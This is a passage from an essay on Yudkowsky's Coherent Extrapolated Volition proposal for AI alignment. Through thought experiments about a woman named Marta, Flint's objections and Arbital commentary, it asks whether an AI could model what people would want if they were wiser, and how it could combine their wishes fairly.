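The third option is circular, because it defines the best method as the one he would choose after using the best method. People who use a method will often endorse it, as Daniel would certainly recommend the suppers. The AI could break the circle by picking a definite process, such as ten copies of the man thinking for a thousand years. But a hundred copies thinking for a million years might find a mistake that the ten had missed, and a still longer process could always check their work.

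Yudkowsky's plan combines these approaches. The programmers write a first procedure that is good enough, the AI uses it to work out what procedure people would want, and that procedure can then replace the first. He did not know whether different starting procedures would all lead to roughly the same final procedure. If they don't, the programmers' first draft partly determines the future of humanity, which is what he was trying to prevent.

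Disagreement among Marta's possible selves might be tolerable if limited. Hardly any of them would want to poison the meadow, so the AI could prevent that without deciding which self had authority. This fits Yudkowsky's idea that distant selves should find it easier to forbid things than to demand them. But the AI may have no answer when Marta asks about the flats.

### Choosing without an answer to find

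There may be no answer to work out in advance. Suppose Marta had finished the whole process, knew everything, and asked what she should do with the meadow. According to the theory, she should do whatever she would want if she knew everything. But she already knows everything, so she has no better-informed self to consult and has to choose. If her wiser self would be making a choice rather than reporting a discovery, Marta may have to make one too, and she could do so this week.

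She could still treat her possible selves as advisers. If most of them regretted selling, she would have a reason to hesitate. How far to follow them depends partly on how settled her own views are. Someone with no strong feelings about larks or housing risks little by deferring to her more thoughtful selves. But if she has walked through the meadow every morning for forty years, she could lose something she loves to a process she barely understands. She can refuse to defer, just as Henry could choose not to read the novel.

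An AI might be able to predict Marta's choice as easily as it could predict a discovery she would make. But she would make that choice on a particular day, after certain conversations and perhaps a bad night's sleep, and she could fairly ask why it should bind her now. If she becomes a different kind of person partly by deciding to keep the meadow, the AI can't consult that person about whether to keep it without first assuming that she does.

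This answer helps Marta more than it helps an AI that has to act for everyone. The AI could leave the decision open, as Yudkowsky requires when extrapolations diverge, and let people make it for themselves. But leaving a decision open can affect the result. If Marta waits ten years, the families who needed the flats will have gone elsewhere.

### Dreams, tweets and star signs

Flint accepted that people can become wiser but doubted that the designers of such an AI would know what to look for in them. He gave three thought experiments besides the robot vacuum.

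An AI could work out what a person would be like if she were wiser, predict what she would dream about, and act on those dreams. Nobody would expect this to go well. Flint asked why acting on her desires should be any better, given that dreams and desires both happen in a mind. The natural reply is that desires, unlike most dreams, are about how things should be. That narrows the choice but doesn't settle it, because a wise woman may still crave cigarettes, and what she craves can differ from what she thinks best and from what she would advise someone else to do. Railton chose what the informed self would wish for the actual person, which seems closer to advice than to craving. Flint argued that the designers need a theory of why one of these is the right thing to consult. Yudkowsky himself noted that someone could replace Fred with a potted plant, decode the waving of its leaves, and call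 the result Fred's volition.

The second experiment concerns how much of a person a model has to contain. Flint imagined a simple program trained on his tweets. For each word, it stores how likely every other word is to come next, and it can produce sentences that sound slightly like him. Extrapolating this table would never make it wiser, because it doesn't contain whatever allows Flint to become wiser. A method that could get wisdom from the table might as well start from a single pixel of his photograph, since it would be using almost nothing about him. A usable model must contain more than the table, but nobody knows how much more.

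Language models can imitate people far better than a table of word pairs can. Suppose one is given everything Marta has written and a long interview with her, and it correctly predicts 80 of her 100 answers to a questionnaire about politics, money and religion. If Marta herself would change 20 answers when retaking it two weeks later, the model predicts her answers about as well as her own earlier ones do. That would be impressive, but it would show only that the model has captured what she thinks now, not how her views would change as she understood more. Two models could give identical answers today even if one contained only her opinions and the other also contained something like the mother-in-law's ability to suspect her own snobbery.

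To test whether a model had captured how Marta grows, researchers would have to use it to predict her answers before an important experience, such as caring for a parent with dementia, and compare the predictions with what she said years later. A close match would be good evidence that it had. But some people change as Daniel did, and a model might predict that change just as accurately, so an accurate prediction would not show that a person had become wiser. Researchers also could not use this method to test predictions about changes that would take more than a lifetime, which are the ones CEV depends on.

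They could also ask the model to speak as a wiser Marta. It would probably give calm, balanced advice, because people have written so much about how wise people talk. They could then check whether it gave her neighbour the same advice. If it did, the advice came from a general idea of wisdom and not from either woman.

In Flint's third experiment, a society that believes the planets control human lives develops machine learning. Its researchers build a simulated world where a person can live for ages and grow wise. When the simulation fails to show the influence of the planets, they assume it is faulty and adjust it until it does. The person inside studies her world carefully and concludes, correctly, that the planets control her life. Flint asked whether she is truly wise. He thought present-day designers might build in their own deepest assumptions without noticing, as these researchers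 did.

The designers could answer that they would use data to correct their mistakes. This works for beliefs about planets, because careful measurements would eventually show that the astrologers were wrong. It works less well for beliefs about how people respond to one another. Suppose the designers believe that kindness nearly always wins people over, and tune the simulated neighbours until they behave that way. Marta forgives them all and they become her friends. She may become kinder, or she may never have to decide whether to be kind to people who stay hostile, and so have no useful advice for anyone who has faced that decision.

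### Borrowing wisdom from the future

Flint saw a pattern in these problems. To build an AI that wiser people will guide, designers have to decide what to model, which experiences to simulate and what to ask at the end, and these decisions seem to require the wisdom the designers hoped to get from those people.

They could ask another AI to make the decisions. Arbital suggests first building one that does what people mean, even when their instructions are ambiguous, and then telling it to carry out CEV. Flint objected that this AI would look in people's minds for what they meant by "wiser" and find that they had no clear idea.

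The designers also could not safely judge the plan by its results. If they launched the AI only when its conclusions seemed right to them, they might reject the wisdom they had asked for. Arbital adds that CEV was supposed to avoid tempting the programmers to take control of the future, and that checking the results could bring the temptation back.

A commenter on Flint's essay thought that passing the problem to another level could still make progress. He felt hopeless about writing down what is good and putting it directly into a machine, somewhat less so about having the machine learn what people value, and better still about giving it feedback on how well it was learning. He did not claim that this would lead to perfection, since people would have to supply enough good information at every level. If each level removed half of the remaining errors, ten levels would leave fewer than one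 in a thousand. But this works only if each level can catch the errors of the one before. If the designers had the same wrong idea of wisdom at every level, the tenth would be no better than the first.

The same commenter suggested that a fair process might matter more than the right answer. A country should not install a dictator even if he is good, because the process would leave most people out and because people who think they have found such a man are often wrong. Similarly, someone who managed to write down what is good and gave it to a powerful AI would be taking over the world with his own values. On this view, Marta's neighbours should have a say about the future even if an AI already knew what they would all want after a thousand years of thought.

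Arbital also argues for CEV partly on the grounds that people could agree on it while they still disagree about what is right. Its example is two scientists who disagree widely about the mass of an electron. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure, or with one in between, but both might accept an AI that worked out the mass from evidence, especially before it had produced an answer.

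It is harder to agree on how to combine people's wishes fairly than on what counts as evidence about electrons. One possibility is a negotiation in which, if talks fail, a randomly chosen person gets to decide everything. This gives everybody the same chance, but suppose that 1 per cent of people want everyone else to suffer, and that the suffering they would cause is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1 and having no future at all is worth 0, then for everyone else, failed talks are worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would do better to give the cruel 1 per cent control of everything in return for a promise not to hurt anybody. Thomas Cederborg pointed out this danger, and in a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted that it was reason enough not to start from such a lottery. He wrote that anyone who could not be relied on to notice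 the problem, possibly including himself, could not be relied on to build CEV.
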